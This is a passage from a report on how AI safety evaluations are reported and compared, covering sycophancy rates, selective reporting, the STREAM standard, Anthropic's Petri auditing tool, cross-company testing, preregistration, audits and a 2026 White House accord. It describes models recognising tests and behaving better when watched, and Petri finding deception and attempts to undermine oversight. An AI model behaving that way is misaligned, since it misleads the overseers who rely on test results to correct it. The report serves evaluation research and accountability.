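OpenAI's two scores let a reader compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, but not ChatGPT with Claude, because Anthropic measures sycophancy with its own tests. Readers could compare companies' failure rates if each company stated these details and kept the important ones the same:

| Detail | How it affects the result |
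|---|---|
| Definition of a failure | A test that counts only open flattery will find less sycophancy than one that also counts agreeing with a user's mistake |
| Test set | Easier prompts produce fewer failures |
| Model version | The developer may have changed the model since the test |
| Number of attempts | With 20 attempts, luck can easily hide the difference between a rate of 5% and one of 15% |
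| Grader | A person or an automated grader may miss failures, or count good answers as bad |
| Safeguards in place | A filter may block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have given |
| Error range | Without one, a reader may mistake luck for progress |

The number of attempts is harder to interpret when the developer can choose which ones to report. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10%, and the developer runs five separate sets of 100 prompts, with 12, 9, 7, 13 and 10 failures. If the developer always reports only the lowest of five results, the published rate will average about 6.6%, and the model will seem a third safer than it is.

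An error range doesn't correct for a developer choosing which of five sets to report. For 7 failures in 100 attempts, the usual 95% range runs from about 3% to 14%. That range includes the true rate of 10%, but it also includes 4%, and the calculation assumes that the developer didn't pick the set. If the developer had combined all five sets, it would have reported a rate close to 10%, with a range of roughly 7% to 13%. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the developer made, including the ones it left out.

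A result of zero can also mislead. If a model never fails in 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would have a 0.97^100 chance, or a little under 5%, of passing all 100. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. A developer that wants to show a rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For a product as popular as ChatGPT, even a rate of 0.1% would mean 500,000 failures a week if each of 500 million weekly users had one relevant conversation.

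Small improvements take even more work to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 7%, a developer would need about 1,350 attempts on each model. Repeating the same 100 prompts provides less information than using new ones, since a model that fails a prompt once will often fail it again.

Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an automated grader misses a fifth of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. For a model that fails 10% of the time, the mistakes almost cancel out, and the measured failure rate is 9.8%. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the measured rate is 2.8%. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the grader's decisions.

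A company can report a useful result in three sentences. The imaginary company Larch could write that the release version of Larch 4, with no extra filters, agreed with a user's false claim in 84 of 1,200 prompts, or 7.0%, with a 95% range of 5.7% to 8.6%. It could add that these were all the attempts it made, name the test set, and say how often human graders agreed with the automated grader. A competitor could then run the same test.

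### STREAM and the reporting of biological and chemical tests

Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, a report should include most of these details. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard after consulting 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the danger being tested for, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions.

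A developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the full version. For the error range, the minimum is to give the range, and the full version also requires stating the number of runs and printing the figures clearly. All the information has to be in the model's own safety report, so a developer gets no credit for a comparison with human experts that appears only in someone else's paper.

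Some of the standard's more unusual criteria cover how a developer reached its conclusion. The developer should say how long its staff had to consider the results before release, whether they disagreed about them, and what results would have changed their minds. In one of the standard's invented examples, three of eight members of a safety team dispute the risk rating, and the report summarises their reasons. If OpenAI had published something similar about GPT-4o in April 2025, users would have known that some testers were uneasy.

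The standard also asks developers to explain any change to a test's usual method, because a change can hide how much a model has improved. OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, included a test of whether a model can solve problems in virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers at SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks, recommend a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The easier version had probably stopped measuring progress. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so this isn't evidence of manipulation. But a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded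 that the danger wasn't growing.

No major developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM. One reason may be that developers are reluctant to say what would prove them wrong, since a company that names a score in advance has much less freedom if its model then reaches that score. None of the three 2025 reports in the comparison said what would prove the developer wrong, although they were among the most detailed available. Effort is probably not the main reason, since McCaslin and colleagues found that they could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences.

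STREAM covers only question-and-answer benchmarks, not human uplift studies or attacks by expert testers, and it grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could therefore get full marks for a complete description of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because readers could at least see that the test was bad.

It also doesn't settle how to compare safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how one company's compare with another's. Measuring safeguards may now be the more important measurement, because developers increasingly release models they consider capable of helping with biological weapons, on the grounds that the safeguards will hold.

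### Petri, a shared test of behaviour

Companies could also use the same test. Petri is free software that Anthropic released in October 2025 for testing how models behave. It works in these steps:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction for a scenario, such as "find out whether the model will hide its own mistake from a manager".
2. An AI model called the auditor acts out the scenario. It writes the messages, invents tools for the tested model to use and makes up their results.
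3. If a conversation goes nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for deception, sycophancy and other unwanted behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial in which researchers used 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January 2026. New scenarios are quick to write, so Petri can adapt to new problems more easily than a fixed list of questions can.

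That flexibility makes its scores harder to compare. The auditor responds to whatever the tested model does, so two models that start from the same instruction may have very different conversations. For a fair comparison, researchers would at least have to use the same instructions and the same versions of the auditor and the judge.

The choice of judge can also affect the scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably. A Claude model judging other Claude models might do the same. Researchers could check for this by having models from several companies judge the same conversations.

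A harder problem is that models can often recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 60% of its tests, its measured failure rate will be 4%. If the next version behaves the same way but recognises 90%, the rate will fall to 1%. The developer could honestly report a fourfold improvement even though the model had only become better at recognising tests.

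Anthropic has tried to make the third version of Petri more realistic with an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the standing instructions and supporting software that the model has in real use. This removes some clues that the model is being tested, but a far-fetched scenario can still reveal the test. Developers can help readers by reporting both the model's failure rate and how often it seemed to recognise a test. The recognition rate will be too low if the model sometimes recognises tests without showing it in its output.

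Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral. This should make it easier for a competitor to adopt the tool. However, a company that runs Petri internally can still choose which scores to publish.

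### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison by running their own behavioural tests on each other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic also used Petri in its work with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

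The results only partly favoured Anthropic's own models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than them overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

OpenAI's test for made-up facts shows how much comparisons between models depend on the definition of failure. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but made more false statements. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 38 wrong. The first makes far fewer false statements but gives only 24 correct answers, compared with 57 for the second. Readers need both counts, because a company could report only the errors to look honest or only the correct answers to look useful.

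A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults and little reason to hide them. But it may test the other company's model less skilfully than its own because it knows that model less well. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Two companies that test each other regularly might also learn to go easy on each other. The exercise was voluntary and did not oblige either company to repeat it.

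### Registering tests in advance

None of these methods stops a developer from running a test and not reporting the result. Advance registration, which made missing drug trials visible, could help. Before starting an important test, Larch would record the test set, the model version, the number of attempts, the grader and the score that would change its decision. If it registered five sets of 100 prompts, it would have to report the results for all five or explain why it hadn't.

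STREAM includes a mild form of preregistration. To get full credit for its conclusions, a developer must state whether it told the public or a credible outside body in advance what would change them. In the standard's example, a fictional developer gives the British and American government testing bodies five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. If the model meets three of them, the developer has to raise the model's risk tier. The developer could still decide after the test that the conditions were poor, but it would have to admit changing them.

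Some tests are so sensitive that a developer wouldn't want to reveal even an outline. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the test plan, a short code computed from the plan's full text. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the code, but anyone who later sees the plan can confirm that it matches. A dishonest developer could register ten plans this way and reveal only the one that worked, so the register would also need to show how many plans the developer hadn't yet revealed.

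A sensible rule would limit registration to tests that the company uses to choose a risk tier or approve a release. But a company could easily evade this rule by running the test informally first and registering it only if the score is good. Registration will therefore work much better if an outsider can inspect the company's computer logs.

Neither California nor the EU requires a public register of AI tests, and no major developer appears to keep one. The closest equivalent in recent reports is OpenAI's use of preset thresholds for GPT-5.5. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice, but readers learned of them only when the results were published and had to trust OpenAI that the thresholds came first.

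### What the standards bodies have produced

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The voluntary guidance covers how to choose a test, run it, and analyse and report the results. It doesn't specify which failures every company should measure, so a developer could follow it closely and still produce a figure that nobody can compare with a competitor's.

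MLCommons, an industry group, has come closer to a common failure measure. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a model thousands of prompts on twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. It grades the model on a five-point scale from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparing its share of unsafe answers with that of reference models. MLCommons has published grades for models from several large developers. However, the benchmark mainly covers everyday harms, so a regulator could not use it to judge whether a model could evade its developer's control.

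AILuminate also addresses the objection that developers will train their models to pass. MLCommons gives developers one set of prompts for practice and grades their models on another set that it keeps secret. A model that has only memorised the practice answers should do worse on the secret set. But outsiders can't check the quality of the secret prompts, so they have to trust MLCommons. It is easier to trust than a developer with its own secret tests, although AI companies take part in MLCommons too.

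The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and their work has run late. For the most capable general-purpose models, companies can rely on the code of practice until there is a formal European standard. The code requires state-of-the-art testing but not a particular test or failure rate, so two companies can comply and still publish figures that readers can't compare.

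Regulators have good reason not to rush a standard. If they had chosen a set of measures in early 2025, they might well have left out sycophancy, and OpenAI could have reported excellent scores while releasing the faulty GPT-4o update. Tests also go out of date as models improve. A standard should therefore include a small set of common measures and leave companies free to report anything else they find. When a test changes, the developer could run the old and new versions once on the same model, so readers can tell whether a better score comes from the model or the test. Google didn't do this when it changed its tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

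### Laws that require or regulate audits

A common measure helps readers interpret the results a company publishes, and an auditor can check whether the company left others out. Illinois will require frontier developers to have audits starting in 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, but legislators cut that provision.

The benefit will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor might check only whether the company followed its own framework, but checking its published figures against its complete records would do more to prevent selective reporting. An auditor who saw all five sets of 100 prompts would notice that the company had published only the best one.

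California has started by setting standards for AI evaluators and registering them, under two September 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. These laws could ease the shortage of auditors that hindered SB 53's proposed audits. But a registry doesn't create demand for audits, so the laws will probably matter more if California later requires audits, or if companies choose registered auditors to meet other states' rules.

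An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. There is good evidence that such leniency occurs, and that changing how auditors are hired can reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and the researchers rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

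A state could pay for AI audits in the same way, by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or hacking risks. There are also few large developers, so an evaluator that lost one as a client might lose much of its income.

Some evaluators try to protect their independence by publishing their own reports. SecureBio follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and additional rules of its own. It has published some of its findings separately from the developer and plans to keep doing so when this would help transparency. Its report on GPT-5.5 gives the kind of detail readers need. SecureBio says it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026 and tested them with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. GPT-5.5 beat every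 human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

Eight days is still short compared with the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests, but SecureBio's report discloses the figure, so readers can take it into account when judging the findings. However, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer could choose a less forthcoming evaluator next time. Laws that guarantee access would do more for independence than an evaluator's own principles.

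### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Most outside evaluators visit briefly or test a model remotely. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

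An evaluator who works alongside the staff could notice tests that never reach a report. They might hear that several colleagues suspect something is slightly wrong with a model, or that a team has rerun a test until the score improved. No published standard can reveal such things, and a visitor is unlikely to see them. Such an evaluator might also have asked about the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack.

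But people who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see things as the company does. They may also depend on it for their access, and a confidentiality agreement could stop them from telling anyone what they learn. A strong version of the pledge would let them choose what to examine, publish their main conclusions without the company's approval, and say publicly if the company refused them access or ended the arrangement early. Without terms like these, the company would get credit for outside scrutiny while still controlling what the public hears.

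The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and that keep them from breaking into other systems;
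- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord applies during training as well as after release, so it could cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover. It also makes senior people responsible for acting on what the auditors find. A board member who has read a report about a dangerous fault will struggle to claim ignorance if it later hurts someone.

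The accord has serious gaps as a remedy for selective reporting. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing their findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the accord specifies no testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually lead to common measures. For now, six auditors could each define a working control differently.

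Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord is also not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". But a signatory that falsely claimed to have kept its promise could still face legal consequences. For example, if it told the public that an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk when none had, it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

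After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor, form an internal team and announce how they will put their internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are set for the controls they are supposed to check.
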